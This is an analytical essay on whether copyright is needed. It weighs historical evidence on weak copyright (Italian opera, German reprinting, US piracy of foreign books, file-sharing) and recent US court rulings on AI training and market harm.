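Public funding has the best theoretical case. If taxpayers gave A her $20,000 and let everyone have the novel for $2, the total gain would be $20,000 (the middle column of the table), compared with $14,000 under copyright. But an official would have to decide that A's novel deserves the money, whereas under copyright 3,000 people show that it does by paying $10 each. Officials would probably fund safe projects too generously, and few writers would want to depend on a government they were attacking.

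On the figures above, abolitionists need these schemes, head starts and authors who would write for nothing to keep, between them, more than 70 per cent of the books. No single scheme has to replace copyright. That seems plausible for academic articles, poetry and popular songs, but it is hard to believe of films that cost $100 million, unless cinemas or some other business that sells seats pays for them.

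### When a rival novel costs almost nothing

Generative AI can lower F, the fixed cost of creating a work. Suppose a model can write a passable thriller for $50. At a margin of $8 per copy, its publisher recovers that cost by selling seven copies, so the incentive argument gives almost no reason to protect the book by copyright. *The algorithmic muse and the public domain* (2025) makes a similar point, that it is unclear whose incentives copyright in AI outputs would strengthen, since the person who typed the prompt may have contributed very little and the developers may already earn enough in other ways.

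Writer A still needs to earn $20,000 from her novel for writing it to be worthwhile, but copyright now does less to protect that income. AI-generated thrillers that use none of her sentences don't infringe her copyright. If they attract half of her 3,000 buyers, she earns $12,000, which is too little to justify writing the novel.

*Creative Ownership in the Age of AI* (Liang and Lu, 2026) proposes a test that could give authors a claim. An output would infringe on a work if the model couldn't have generated it without that work in its training data, whether or not the two look alike. Suppose novels lie along a line, existing ones sit at 0, 1, 5 and 10, and a model can generate anything between the lowest and highest novels in its training data. Without the novel at 0, the model couldn't generate anything below 1, and without the one at 10, it couldn't generate anything above 5. Outputs between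 1 and 5, which make up 40 per cent of the model's range, don't depend on any single novel, so the model may produce them freely.

As more novels accumulate, the gaps at the two ends usually become tiny compared with the whole line. Liang and Lu prove that the free share approaches 100 per cent if radically new works are rare enough. But if somebody writes a novel at 100, the free range becomes 1 to 10, which is 9 per cent of the total, and later breakthroughs can keep reopening the gap. They suggest that genre fiction may fit the first case and literary fiction the second. An ordinary thriller writer would then soon have no claim, even under a test designed to help her, while a highly original novelist might keep hers.

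Liang and Lu warn that people may have less reason to write if nearly everything is free, and that the public loses much of what the technology could offer if too much depends on permission. They don't calculate how much generation the law should permit. Of the models they review, Yang and Zhang's (2025) comes closest to an answer. In that model, generous fair use can make society better off when training data are plentiful but does harm when new human work is scarce.

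The best level of protection may therefore depend on how much AI developers still need people to write. *Generative artificial intelligence reduces social welfare through model collapse* (2026) calculates society's gain when AI replaces human work completely as the savings in costs minus the loss of quality from models training on their own output. If a human report costs $10 to produce and a generated one $1, society is $4 better off when the loss of quality is valued at $5, and $3 worse off when it is valued at $12.

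Stronger rights might not protect the supply of human work either. In Dai, Farboodi and colleagues' model (*Market Design for AI*, 2026), creators earn nothing under free use, and they still earn too little under individual rights because a dominant AI company can hold down the price. The most original creators lose the most, since the company prefers representative data. Dai and colleagues propose that an intermediary bargain for all creators together, but they assume the intermediary knows what each person contributed.

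Cheap generation therefore weakens the incentive argument for existing copyright. If A can't make her $20,000 even with that copyright, keeping the price of copies at $10 shuts out readers of other books without getting hers written. Defenders of copyright can conclude that she needs a broader right, and abolitionists can conclude that somebody has to pay her another way.

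## Evidence from places, periods and markets with weak copyright

Nobody can observe the same country both with and without copyright to measure what share of new works depends on it. Economists and historians have instead looked for cases where the law protected some authors and not others, preferably because of a historical accident such as a war.

### Output in places with little copyright

In the eighteenth century, an Italian theatre paid a composer once for a new opera, and other theatres could then stage it from a copied score without paying him. Napoleon conquered Lombardy and Venetia early, and in 1801 they adopted French copyright law, which protected a work until ten years after its author's death. The states that France took over after 1804 received the new French civil code, which had no copyright provisions.

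*Copyrights and Creativity* (Giorcelli and Moser, 2020) uses this accident of timing to compare changes in opera production in Lombardy and Venetia with those in six other Italian states. It covers 2,598 operas that opened between 1770 and 1900. After 1801, the number of new operas per year rose by about two more in each of the two states with copyright than in the others. The quality of new operas also rose, judged by their success at the time and by how long theatres kept performing them.

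This is the best evidence that some copyright is better than none, but only two states made the early change, and Milan and Venice already had two of Italy's leading opera houses. Composers also moved towards the states that protected them, and an opera that a Neapolitan wrote in Milan instead of Naples would add to Lombardy's total but not to Italy's. The right was also unusually easy to enforce, because a composer's agent had to watch a few dozen theatres rather than thousands of readers.

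Abolitionists prefer the example of Germany. The German scholar Eckhard Höffner's two-volume study, reviewed in Löhr's *Die Ökonomie des Urheberrechts* (2012), compares authors' protection in Germany, England and France from the sixteenth to the mid-nineteenth century. England had a copyright statute from 1710, while German publishers often reprinted one another's books across the borders of dozens of small states. *Germany and Its Industrial Rise*, a post on Mises Wire, a libertarian site that favours abolition, repeats his main figure from *Der Spiegel*, that England published about 1,000 new works a year, a tenth of the German number. Höffner argues that the threat of reprints forced German publishers to issue cheap editions quickly, so more people bought books and more people wrote them.

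He also says that Sigismund Hermbstädt, a Berlin professor, earned more from an 1806 book on leather tanning than Mary Shelley did from *Frankenstein*. A writer on IPKat (2010), a blog on intellectual property law, wondered how Hermbstädt earned so much. A comparison of two writers is weak evidence for or against copyright.

The larger problem is that Germany did have some copyright protection. Prussia's civil code of 1794 banned unauthorised reprinting, according to Primary Sources on Copyright's *Reprinting Provisions in the Prussian Civil Code*. In 1837 Prussia passed a fuller statute, and the German Confederation agreed on a minimum term of ten years for all its members. *Der Spiegel*'s most striking number, 14,000 new German publications in one year, is for 1843, six years later. The historian Monika Dommann asks how much the law mattered compared with printing technology, intellectual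 circles, censorship and political upheaval. Höffner compares whole countries, so he cannot hold those factors constant. His figures do show that a busy book trade can exist with patchy protection, but abolitionists usually draw a stronger conclusion from them.

### The United States before 1891

Until 1891 the United States protected American authors but put foreign works in the public domain, so a printer in Philadelphia could reprint Dickens without paying him. American writers complained that cheap English novels were driving them out of the market. *Does Copyright Piracy Pay* (Khan, 2004) tested this and related complaints against publishers' accounts, book prices and the careers of several hundred authors.

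According to a much-quoted 1834 estimate, the average American book cost $1.20 and the average foreign reprint 75 cents. Khan points out that nobody knows how the compiler calculated this, and that an average over all books mixes gilt-edged histories with crime stories on yellow paper. She compared about 750 editions published by Ticknor & Fields of Boston between 1832 and 1858. Among books of the same type with the same production costs, the American ones sold for about 11 per cent less than the foreign reprints.

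So foreign books didn't undercut American ones at that firm. But American books may have been priced low because of competition, or because readers thought they were worse. Khan accepts that her data can't rule out that American authors would have got better terms if foreign authors had been protected. But she notes that publishers offered American authors higher royalties as the century went on, when competition should have pushed royalties down.

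Khan also drew a sample of 758 authors from biographical dictionaries. If piracy had discouraged Americans from writing for a living, many more should have done so after 1891. The share of professional writers did rise, but among fiction writers the largest increase came with people born in the 1840s and 1850s, who Khan reckons had entered the market before the law changed. This test is weak because fiction writers of that generation were about 34, on average, when their first book appeared, so someone born in 1858 would have started around 1892, after the law changed.

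Her study describes how publishers raced one another in the early decades, when a dozen printers working at once could reprint one of Walter Scott's novels in twenty-four hours. The rush led to mistakes, and the Philadelphia firm Carey & Lea left a whole chapter out of Scott's *The Pirate*. Firms began paying foreign authors for early proofs, which gave them a head start but no legal protection. Carey & Lea paid Scott $1,475 for his life of Napoleon, and Ticknor & Fields offered Robert Browning £60 for the sheets of *Men and Women*.

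From the 1840s the large publishers also followed a custom called trade courtesy. Each firm left certain authors to the others, so Harper Brothers had Edward Bulwer-Lytton and Carey & Lea had Frederick Marryat. The first firm to announce a new author had the claim to him. Firms that broke the custom could expect threats and retaliation. Khan calls this arrangement synthetic copyright, and finds no fall in Ticknor & Fields' profit margins before 1860.

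Abolitionists can fairly cite this as proof that publishers will find ways to pay authors when the law doesn't make them. But trade courtesy worked by stopping rivals from copying, which gave publishers an exclusive right without a statute. A competition authority today would probably call it a cartel. The accounts also end before the trade's roughest years. From 1875, new series such as the Lakeside Library sold foreign novels at prices meant to compete with American dime novels.

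When a US government commissioner surveyed printers and publishers in 1900, 41 of the 64 who gave a view said that piracy had been harmful, and 15 said it had been beneficial. About half of those who answered a question on prices thought the 1891 copyright law had raised them. The respondents had a stake in the issue, and the survey presumably missed the reprint firms that the law had put out of business.

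Khan concluded that the United States gained from piracy while it was a developing country, and that it changed the law once it had more authors of its own to protect. In *Grand Theft AI* (Khan 2025), a post on her university website, she restates the finding strongly, saying that weak copyright in that era raised economic progress and social welfare. She was more careful in the original paper, where she said her data couldn't give an exact estimate of the total effect on welfare. Her figures also leave out the losses of Dickens and other foreign authors. The most important point for a debate about repeal is that American authors had copyright the whole time, so the study shows only what happened when their foreign competitors went unprotected. Those foreign authors could still earn a living in their own countries.

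### Prices after Britain's 1814 extension

Höffner blames copyright for expensive English books. *Dead poets' property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2018) uses an 1814 change in British law to test that claim more precisely.

Before 1814, copyright in a British book lasted fourteen years, plus another fourteen if the author was still alive when the first term ended. The Act of 1814 gave every book twenty-eight years, or the author's lifetime if that was longer. Authors who survived the first term gained little, because they already had twenty-eight years and few could expect to live much longer than that. The term doubled for books whose authors had died during the first fourteen years. Parliament added the change to a bill about sending free copies to libraries and hardly discussed it, so publishers had not lobbied for it.

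Li and colleagues compared price changes for books by dead authors and books by living ones, which removes the effect of anything that changed all book prices alike, such as cheaper paper or rising literacy. Doubling the copyright term was associated with a price rise of roughly 50 per cent. As a check, they looked at books whose authors had died between fourteen and twenty-eight years after the first edition. These books already had the full twenty-eight years of copyright, and their prices showed no such rise.

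The explanation is that publishers charged rich readers and lending libraries a high price first and brought out a cheap edition later. A longer copyright let them put off the cheap edition for longer. Suppose the most each reader would pay is spread evenly between $0 and $20, and copies cost nothing to make. A publisher with copyright for one period charges $10, and competition then makes the book free. With copyright for two periods, he charges $13.33 in the first and $6.67 in the second. He earns a third more, eager readers pay more, and patient readers pay $6.67 for a book they would have got for free.

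The size of the effect is uncertain. *Dead Poet's Property* (Li, MacGarvie and Moser, 2015), an earlier version that used 1,072 editions by 137 authors, put it at 147 per cent. Both versions find that copyright raised prices, as the incentive argument predicts, since copyright can only pay authors by raising prices. Some of the money reached them. *Effects of Copyrights on Science* (Biasi and Moser, 2017) cites other historical work which found that lengthening short terms raised payments to authors and allowed men from lower social classes to become writers.

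### Books that existed already

Biasi and Moser studied a sudden cut in copyright protection. In 1942 the US government seized the American copyrights of enemy owners, including the publishers of German science books, and sold American publishers six-month licences to reprint them. Nobody could extend a licence, so each publisher knew that a rival might get the next one. The average price of the books fell by 25 per cent. The price of Beilstein's handbook of organic chemistry fell from $2,000 to $400 a set, and its American publisher sold more than 600 sets.

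To test whether cheaper books led to more science, Biasi and Moser tracked citations to 283 of the reprinted books in chemistry and mathematics, and to 247 Swiss books in the same fields. Swiss authors also wrote mainly in German, but Switzerland was neutral and kept its copyrights. Biasi and Moser then compared citations by authors writing in English, who could easily get the reprints, with citations by everyone else. Combining the two comparisons, they estimate that the programme raised English-language citations to the German books by 67 per cent.

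Libraries seem to be the reason. Swiss books stayed concentrated in a few rich institutions, while the reprints spread to poorer ones. *Confiscation of German Copyrights Boosted US Math and Science* (NBER, 2018) reports that loans recorded on old lending cards in Stanford's copies peaked around 1955, about when citations did.

Price can't fully explain the increase in citations, though. By 1941 Germany had stopped its publishers from shipping new orders, and the US government had blocked payments to them. The reprints therefore ended a wartime shortage as well as lowering the price. That may help explain the strong response Biasi and Moser find, with citations rising by about 43 per cent for each 10 per cent cut in price.

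This study is limited evidence for abolition because German chemists had already written the books, expecting copyright, before the American policy of 1942. It shows the benefit of access but not the loss if weaker copyright leads to fewer new books. That loss is probably small in science, where universities pay researchers to write, but may be larger for thrillers, whose writers have no such salary.

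Copyright can also keep an old book out of the shops. Heald (2014), in *How Copyright Keeps Works Disappeared*, sorted a random sample of 2,266 fiction titles on sale new at Amazon by date of first publication. More came from the 1880s than from the 1980s, though publishers brought out far more fiction in the 1980s. Heald's explanation is that anyone may reprint a Victorian novel, while reprinting a novel from 1985 requires the permission of a copyright owner who may have lost interest in it.

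His sampling exaggerates the difference, because a popular public-domain book has many editions, each of which could be drawn. As downes.ca's *The Hole in Our Collective Memory* recounts, he himself gave the example of *Paradise Lost*, which had 401 editions, and a forgotten novel, *A Wife out of Egypt*, which had one. Counting each title once would narrow the gap. He also left out second-hand copies, which most people would look for if they wanted an out-of-print novel. Defenders of copyright have produced data in which copyrighted titles are more likely to be on sale than public-domain ones.

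A simpler count avoids the sampling problem but has no comparison group. Of 10,027 books published in the United States in 1930, only 174 were still in print in 2001, according to Landes and Posner's figures, quoted by Li and colleagues. A copyright that lasted until 2001 earned little or nothing for the owners of the other 9,853. Some of those books had already lost protection because their owners had not renewed it after twenty-eight years, as the law then required, and others would have gone out of print under any law because nobody wanted them.

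### File-sharing and lost sales

In all these cases, people copied works by hand or in print. When Napster launched in 1999, copies of songs began to spread in seconds, and American record sales fell for more than a decade. Economists still disagree about how much of the fall Napster and its successors caused.

In *The Effect of File Sharing on Record Sales*, the economists Felix Oberholzer-Gee and Koleman Strumpf (2007) matched 1.75 million downloads from late 2002 with the American sales of 680 albums. Popular albums get many downloads and many buyers, so simply comparing the two would have been misleading. To isolate the effect of downloading, they used German school holidays, when German teenagers left more files available online. This made downloading easier in the United States without changing how much Americans liked an album. The estimated effect on sales was statistically indistinguishable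 from zero.

Stan Liebowitz disputed this for years. Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf did not release their download data, so he could not rerun the main analysis, but he rechecked several supporting tests that used public figures and argued that they failed. He also doubted that German pupils could have affected American downloads enough for the method to work. In his own study, he compared record sales in American cities with different levels of internet use and concluded that file-sharing had caused the entire decline. However, video games, DVDs and the web itself may also have reduced record sales in well-connected cities.

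Oberholzer-Gee and Strumpf compared albums with one another over a few months, so their method could detect people downloading an album instead of buying it. Liebowitz's side seems right that it would miss people who got used to free music and slowly stopped going to record shops.

Surveys give figures in between. Rafael Rob and Joel Waldfogel estimated in 2006, from a survey of American college students, that each downloaded album replaced about a fifth of a purchase, and possibly much more. Students have little money and plenty of time, so the rate may differ for other people.

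The European Commission paid for the largest survey, in which the Dutch consultancy Ecorys questioned nearly 30,000 people in Germany, Britain, Spain, France, Poland and Sweden. Ecorys delivered its report in 2015, but the Commission didn't publish it until 2017, after a member of the European Parliament requested it under access-to-documents rules. Ecorys found no robust evidence that illegal copying displaced sales of music, books, games and films combined. For games, the estimate suggested that illegal copying increased sales, perhaps because the makers are good at turning illegal players into paying ones.

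Recent blockbuster films were the exception. For every ten that people watched illegally, they paid for four fewer. Watching the same film illegally a second time displaced about half as many paid viewings as the first. Ecorys put the total loss on recent top films at about 5 per cent of sales.

People who call piracy harmless often quote Ecorys's general result and omit its finding on films, while the studios do the reverse. Neither gives a fair account of the study. Its margins of error for most media were so wide that a large loss would have fitted the data, and the researchers said that failing to prove an effect is different from proving there is none. They also relied on what people chose to admit in a questionnaire. If the 40 per cent figure for films applied to A's novel, 1,000 downloads would cost her $4,000. But that figure was for popular new films, and Ecorys had no reliable figure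 for books.

### Music after Napster

Lost sales matter to the incentive argument only if they lead to less or worse work. In a paper published in 2012, Waldfogel tested whether music had got worse by rating the songs and albums of each year. He used critics' lists of the best albums ever made, and he used later sales and radio play to compare how well each year's songs had held their audience, allowing for the fact that all songs fade. He found no sign that new music had got worse since Napster, and the sales and radio measures suggested that it had improved. A slide presentation hosted by WIPO, the UN agency for intellectual property, cites him for a similar result on the number of new songs.

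Lunney studied the American record industry from 1961 to 2015 and found that years with more revenue had fewer and worse hit songs. He attributes this to very rich stars making fewer records.

Both results count against any prediction made in 2000 that file-sharing would silence musicians, but they are weaker evidence for repealing copyright. The cost of making and selling music collapsed in the same years, since a laptop could replace a studio and a website could replace a record shop. Waldfogel says that falling costs may have made up for falling revenue. Because both changes happened at once, nobody can tell how much good music there would have been if costs had fallen but copyright had stayed effective. Recent music is also hard to grade fairly because critics and radio stations have had less time to forget the bad songs, though Waldfogel tried to correct for that.

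### Early years and later years

The evidence for copyright is strongest for the first years of a work's life. Italian composers wrote more once they had any copyright protection, and payments to British authors rose when a short term became somewhat longer. Ecorys found the clearest displacement for newly released films and a lower rate for repeat viewing.

The balance is different for the later years of copyright. Giorcelli and Moser found much less evidence that the number of operas increased when states lengthened copyright beyond its original term. Biasi and Moser interpret the historical research as showing that basic protection, no longer than the author's life, can encourage new work. An author's decision to write a novel can hardly depend on what it might earn for her grandchildren. Readers still pay for the longer term. The British extension raised prices, and German science books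 found new users once they were cheaper. In 2001, most books from 1930 earned nothing for anyone.

These studies give reformers a good case for cutting the present copyright term by decades. But no historical study identifies the best term, and the British change was from fourteen years to twenty-eight, both far shorter than today's life plus seventy years.

Abolitionists can reasonably answer that the opera study covers one art in one country, and that Khan and Waldfogel found creative work surviving serious gaps in copyright protection. But some protection remained in those cases, and repeal would remove all of it.

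### Instant copying that is also legal

In each case above, copying was slow or some protection remained, and usually both were true. If copyright were repealed today, anyone could sell a perfect copy of a new book on the day it came out.

| Setting | How fast others could copy | What still protected the seller |
|---|---|---|
| Italian states without copyright | As fast as a copyist could write out a score | A fee for the premiere |
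| German states | As fast as a printer could reset the type | Prussia's ban of 1794 and, from 1837, broader laws |
| Foreign books in the United States | In a day at best, for a rushed reprint | Trade courtesy and copyright at home |
| German science books after 1942 | As fast as a US publisher could reprint | Temporary licences |
| File-sharing after 1999 | In seconds | Copyright itself |

File-sharing, which looks like the closest parallel to abolition, was illegal. Courts closed Napster within two years, and Apple's music store and later Spotify paid the record companies because the law required a licence. Repealing copyright would end those payments, so the 40 per cent figure for blockbusters is a poor guide to what studios would lose if cinemas could show any film without paying.

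The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because none of these authors had spent years adapting to a world without copyright. Crowdfunding barely existed when Napster opened, and Scott's readers couldn't pay him a monthly subscription. Such schemes might grow a great deal if authors had nothing else to rely on. Trade courtesy is some evidence that they would, because publishers invented it within a few decades of needing it. But trade courtesy depended on a few firms that knew one another and could punish cheating, and nobody could enforce it against millions of people with phones.

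## How courts have judged harm from AI training

An author like Andrea Bartz can complain that AI training costs her money in three ways. The AI company could have paid her for a licence to train on her novels. Its chatbot may reproduce passages for people who would otherwise have bought the books. The chatbot may also help thousands of people write thrillers that contain none of her sentences but draw away her readers, which is called market dilution. American judges consider all three under the fourth fair use factor, the effect of the use on the market for the work, but they disagree about which of these harms count.

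### Three American cases

Judge William Alsup of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled on Bartz v. Anthropic in June 2025. He was deciding whether Anthropic could win without a trial, so he accepted the authors' account wherever the evidence was unclear. Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books. It later bought millions of print books and had contractors cut off the bindings and scan the pages. The authors did not allege that Claude had shown users any of their text, because Anthropic had put filters between its models and the public. Alsup called the training "exceedingly transformative", meaning that it used the books for a very different purpose from the original. That finding weighs strongly in favour of fair use.

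Two days later Judge Vince Chhabria, of the same court, ruled in *Kadrey v. Meta*. Thirteen authors, including the comedian Sarah Silverman, had sued Meta for training its Llama language models on their books. Midpage's *Kadrey v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2025) recounts that Meta first tried to license books, ran into logistical problems and downloaded them from pirate libraries instead. Chhabria also found the training highly transformative and ruled for Meta, but he stressed that he had not declared the company's conduct lawful. Publishers Weekly's *Meta wins AI copyright case but judge writes roadmap for authors revenge* quotes him as saying that the plaintiffs had "made the wrong arguments and failed to develop a record" for the right one.

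The third case, which began before today's chatbots, involves Westlaw, a legal research service owned by Thomson Reuters. Westlaw's editors write headnotes, short summaries of the points of law in each court opinion. Ross Intelligence, a start-up, wanted to build a search engine that answered lawyers' questions with passages from court opinions, which are in the public domain. It hired a contractor to write about 25,000 training memos, each with a legal question and four to six passages labelled from "great" to "irrelevant". The contractor's staff based thousands of the questions on Westlaw headnotes because that was easier than writing questions from scratch.

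On 29 September 2026 the US Court of Appeals for the Third Circuit ruled for Thomson Reuters in *Thomson Reuters Enterprise Centre GmbH; West Publishing Corp v. ROSS Intelligence Inc*. The opinion by Judge Tamika Montgomery-Reeves (2026) upheld a finding that Ross had infringed the copyright in 2,243 headnotes and that its use of them did not qualify as fair use.

| Case | Unpaid training fees | Outputs that repeat the work | Competition from new works or products |
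|---|---|---|---|
| *Bartz* | Not a harm that counts | Not alleged | Not a harm that counts |
| *Kadrey* | Not a harm that counts | Too little to matter | A harm in principle, but not proved |
| *Ross* | A harm | None shown to users | A harm, because Ross was a direct rival |

### Unpaid licence fees

Alsup assumed that a market for training licences could develop, and he had some evidence for it. In spring 2024 an Anthropic executive emailed major publishers about licences and then let the conversations lapse. Another technology company soon reached a deal with one major publisher. Alsup held that lost licence fees did not count as harm, because copyright did not entitle the authors to charge for that kind of use. Chhabria also refused to count them, because he found the argument for doing so circular, as Bohannan had said of such claims in general.

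The Third Circuit did count them, finding that a market in such licences was forming quickly for headnotes, according to Mills (2026) in *AI Training Fair Use Blocked Where Licensing Markets Exist*. The judges noted that Thomson Reuters was already training its own AI products on its headnotes, and they thought a market could exist even if no outsider had yet bought a licence. The trial judge, Stephanos Bibas, had reasoned similarly. He recognised a potential market for training data because Ross had failed to show that there wasn't one, according to Mondaq's *Copying Westlaw headnotes to train AI legal search competitor is not fair*.

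A court can avoid the circularity by settling the other fair use factors first. If Ross's purpose was too close to Westlaw's to be excused, Ross needed a licence and Thomson Reuters lost a fee. But the lost fee then adds nothing to the case against Ross, because the court must find the use unfair before it can conclude that Ross owed it.

The Copyright Office's May 2025 report said that where licences for training are available, copying without one will count against the company under the fourth factor. Where the obstacles to licensing are insurmountable, it said, there is no working market to harm. On this approach, a company has less freedom to train without a licence as other companies sign licensing deals, even if its own copying does not change.

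An abolitionist would say that the deals prove little. A company may pay for a training licence mainly because it fears a lawsuit, and that fear would vanish with copyright. But publishers can also sell clean files or access to archives that outsiders can't reach. They could still charge for these after repeal, though not for permission to train.

### Outputs that repeat the work

None of the leading cases is about a chatbot that recites a novel, which would be the closest parallel to ordinary piracy. Judge Alsup said several times that infringing outputs would have made *Bartz* a different case and that the plaintiffs remained free to bring it. In *Kadrey*, experts trying to extract the plaintiffs' books from Llama got no more than about fifty words of any one book, and Judge Chhabria concluded that nobody could use the model to read a book without buying it. Ross's legal search tool never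 showed Westlaw's headnotes to its customers.

The *New York Times* has alleged since December 2023 that OpenAI's models can reproduce its articles word for word. Mills reported in October 2026 that the cases directly testing generative AI were still in progress.

An abolitionist has two replies to the objection that chatbots can recite copyrighted text. The first is that few people would extract a novel from a chatbot page by page when a pirate library offers the whole file, so the displacement rate would be tiny. This is plausible for novels but less so for news articles or song lyrics, which are short enough to fit in one answer. The second is that authors have no right to the customers they lose. This applies to any text a chatbot might recite, but an abolitionist who argues it concedes that the author may be worse off.

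Ross is a more awkward case for both sides, because it took customers from Westlaw without repeating Westlaw's text to them. It advertised against Westlaw, charged similar prices, and won over some law firms, but what it gave them was public court opinions. The Third Circuit held that training was only an intermediate step towards a rival service, and that Ross's use was "minimally transformative at best" (quoted in TechSpot's *A court just ruled that training an AI on someone else's editorial*, 2026). An abolitionist will compare Ross to the second bookshop on the street. Thomson Reuters can reply that Ross, unlike that bookseller, used its rival's work, taking thousands of questions from headnotes that editors had been paid to write.

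A few months earlier, in April 2026, the same appeals court, the Third Circuit, had found that another company's copying was probably fair use. UpCodes runs a searchable database of building codes, and it had republished, word for word, technical standards that governments had written into law. Sterne Kessler's *Third Circuit probes fair use in Thomson Reuters v Ross Intelligence* attributes the result largely to the failure of the standards' owner, ASTM, to prove that UpCodes was taking its market. UpCodes also had the better purpose, since it was telling people what the law is. But UpCodes won even though it showed the public every word it copied, while the company that lost showed none, so these cases can't depend on whether the public sees the copied text.

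### Market dilution

Alsup quickly dismissed the dilution argument. He assumed that training would lead to an explosion of competing books, but compared the authors' complaint to an objection that teaching schoolchildren to write well would do the same. Copyright, he wrote, exists to advance original works and "not to protect authors against competition". An abolitionist could say the same, but Alsup was not one, and he went on to order a trial over the pirated copies.

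According to Mass Law Blog, Chhabria thought the comparison with schoolchildren was "inapt" because one person with a language model can mass-produce text for sale, with an effect on the market for novels that teaching has never had. Law360's *Meta Beats 'Half-Hearted' Harm Args In AI Fair Use Suit* reports that he worried generated books, songs and images could "dramatically undermine the market for those works" and so people's incentive to make them. He therefore treated dilution as a question about incentives, which the fourth factor is supposed to protect.

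Chhabria thought a flood of AI-generated books would do little to the sales of famous writers, but could badly hurt ordinary romance and spy novels and keep the next Agatha Christie from being noticed. The U.S. Copyright Office's summary of the ruling, *Kadrey v Meta Platforms Inc*, calls this harm "indirect substitution". Chhabria called it highly relevant to disputes of this kind. He also rejected Meta's suggestion that making developers pay for training text would be against the public interest.

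In *Kadrey*, the authors suing Meta barely raised dilution. The law firm Finnegan explains that they needed to win decisively on the fourth fair use factor, market harm, because the training was so transformative, but they offered no meaningful evidence of dilution. Meta had filed an expert's analysis that found no effect on their sales. A defendant normally has to prove fair use, but in *Kadrey* the authors' lack of evidence decided the matter. In *Ross*, Judge Bibas held the missing evidence against the defendant. Until judges agree on who has to prove what, the burden of proof may affect the outcome of a dilution claim as much as the facts do.

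#### What the harm is compared with

To show harm from copying, and not merely from AI, an author has to compare the threat to her books when developers may copy them with the threat when they may not, which is how Chhabria framed the question. Suppose author A earns $8 a copy on her novel, and generated thrillers take 1,500 of the 3,000 people who would have bought it. If developers could train only on old or licensed books, their thrillers would be duller and might take 200. The copying has then cost her 1,300 sales, or $10,400, and she would have lost the other $1,600 to AI without it.

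But the figure changes if the comparison is between training with and without A's novel alone. A model trained on every thriller except hers would write nearly as well, so leaving hers out would win back almost none of her lost readers. The same is true of every author, yet together they may have lost half their readers. The Supreme Court has dealt with a version of this problem by asking what would happen if conduct like the defendant's became unrestricted and widespread. Under that test, the right comparison is between copying all the thrillers and copying none.

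Abolitionists find dilution the easiest of the three complaints to answer, because the author's loss doesn't depend on readers seeing a copy of her work. If a model trained only on licensed books took as many of A's readers, she would be as badly off and would have no claim. Chhabria's comparison is a partial reply, since copying makes the competition stronger, but nobody had shown in court how much stronger. Studies of authors' markets are a separate matter from the legal theory. Abolitionists also have reason to be careful about quoting Alsup, because he argued only that this competition is outside copyright's concern, and A could still lose her living to it.

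#### The Copyright Office and its critics

The Copyright Office had endorsed the dilution theory a month before Chhabria did, in a report that it labelled a pre-publication version. It argued that the speed and scale of generated content threatened to dilute markets for works of the same kind as those in the training data, but admitted that the theory was in uncharted territory. It thought some training uses would be fair and others not, and that fair use was least likely to cover the commercial use of vast collections of works to make competing content, especially after illegal access.

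The Electronic Frontier Foundation attacked the report in a post that appears on Techdirt, a technology blog, as Techdirt's *The U.S. Copyright Office’s Draft Report On AI Training Errs*. Its example is a model that trains on one of Julia Quinn's *Bridgerton* novels among millions of other works. If somebody later uses that model to produce romance novels, the Office would count any fall in Quinn's sales against the training. The post makes four objections:

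- The theory confuses training with what people later do with the model.
- No relevant precedent supports it.
- It assumes, without evidence, that fans of a bestselling author will settle for any romance novel.
- Competition from different works is not the kind of harm that counts, even if it reduces sales.

The objection about precedent was stronger in May 2025, before Chhabria endorsed the dilution theory. But his endorsement didn't decide his case, and no court had yet ruled against a generative AI company on dilution alone. The point about *Bridgerton* holds for famous writers, as Chhabria allowed, but it has little bearing on a first novelist whose name doesn't sell books. The main disagreement is over whether dilution is the right kind of harm. The statute refers to the effect on the "potential market for or value of" the work, which is broad enough for either reading.

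Mass Law Blog suggests that if such broad dangers need a remedy at all, collective or compulsory licensing may work better than fair use cases. That seems right about the remedy, because a judge can order a company to pay thirteen plaintiffs, but if the harm falls on everyone who writes romance novels, most of the people harmed won't be plaintiffs.

### The pirated library

Judge Alsup treated Anthropic's pirated library separately from the training. Anthropic had kept the books permanently, including many it had decided never to train on, and he held that these copies "plainly displaced demand for Authors' books — copy for copy".

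The loss was still small for any one author. Anthropic's library held five pirated copies of Bartz's novel *The Herd*. Buying them at $10 each would have cost $50, and she would have received only part of that. If Anthropic had bought used copies, as it later did for many books, she would have received nothing. Alsup responded that Anthropic had not bought used copies when it built the pirated library. He also responded to the argument that one lost sale was too small to consider, saying he had to ask what would follow if the law condoned such conduct generally. Anthropic's own lawyer had told him that letting researchers take any textbook they wanted would destroy academic publishing.

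The case never reached the trial he had ordered. Anthropic agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion, and the settlement received final approval in July 2026, Mills reports. It covers roughly 480,000 books at about $3,100 each and required the company to destroy the pirated files. The payment was not based on lost sales. If a jury had found the infringement wilful, it could have awarded between $360 million and $72 billion in statutory damages for that many books.

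To an abolitionist, the gap between $50 and $3,100 looks like proof that the law isn't compensating anyone, and the $3,100 plainly doesn't measure what Bartz lost. Defenders of copyright can say that a company that had to pay only the shop price when caught would have no reason to buy first. But this is an argument for deterrence, and it assumes that the copying should be deterred. The settlement also means that Alsup's ruling on training will not be appealed, and one trial judge's ruling does not bind other judges.

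In *Kadrey*, Chhabria held that "unmitigated piracy" was not enough to defeat Meta's fair use defense, because the downloads served a transformative purpose and the plaintiffs had not shown that Meta's use of pirate libraries had caused significant market harm. Two judges in one courthouse thus disagreed in the same week about whether downloading a pirated book to train on it needs its own justification. Chhabria's ruling covered only the thirteen plaintiffs and left open their separate claim that Meta had uploaded pirated books to others while downloading them.

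Some plaintiffs now complain mainly about how a company got the text. Canadian news publishers sued Anthropic on 19 October 2026, alleging that it scraped their sites in breach of the sites' terms and bypassed technical barriers against copying.

### How far the Ross ruling reaches

The Third Circuit's decision is narrower than Mills's summary of it, which says that training isn't fair use wherever a licensing market exists or is emerging. The case involved a direct competitor, Ross, that used the headnotes for what the judges called a "highly similar purpose", and they described the dispute as "no more than an ordinary copyright case". Montgomery-Reeves also noted that Ross's system "was not a generative AI" and would return only passages from existing opinions. Law360's *3rd Circ. AI Ruling May Reach Beyond Westlaw Content Fight* says that the court went out of its way to make this point,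 and that copyright lawyers expect litigants in the generative AI cases to test the reach of the court's reasoning almost immediately.

Alsup had made the same distinction more than a year earlier, when he declined to follow Bibas's ruling. Ross had used material from one tool for finding court opinions to train another. Alsup thought a closer comparison to Claude would be a system that read legal texts and wrote new ones.

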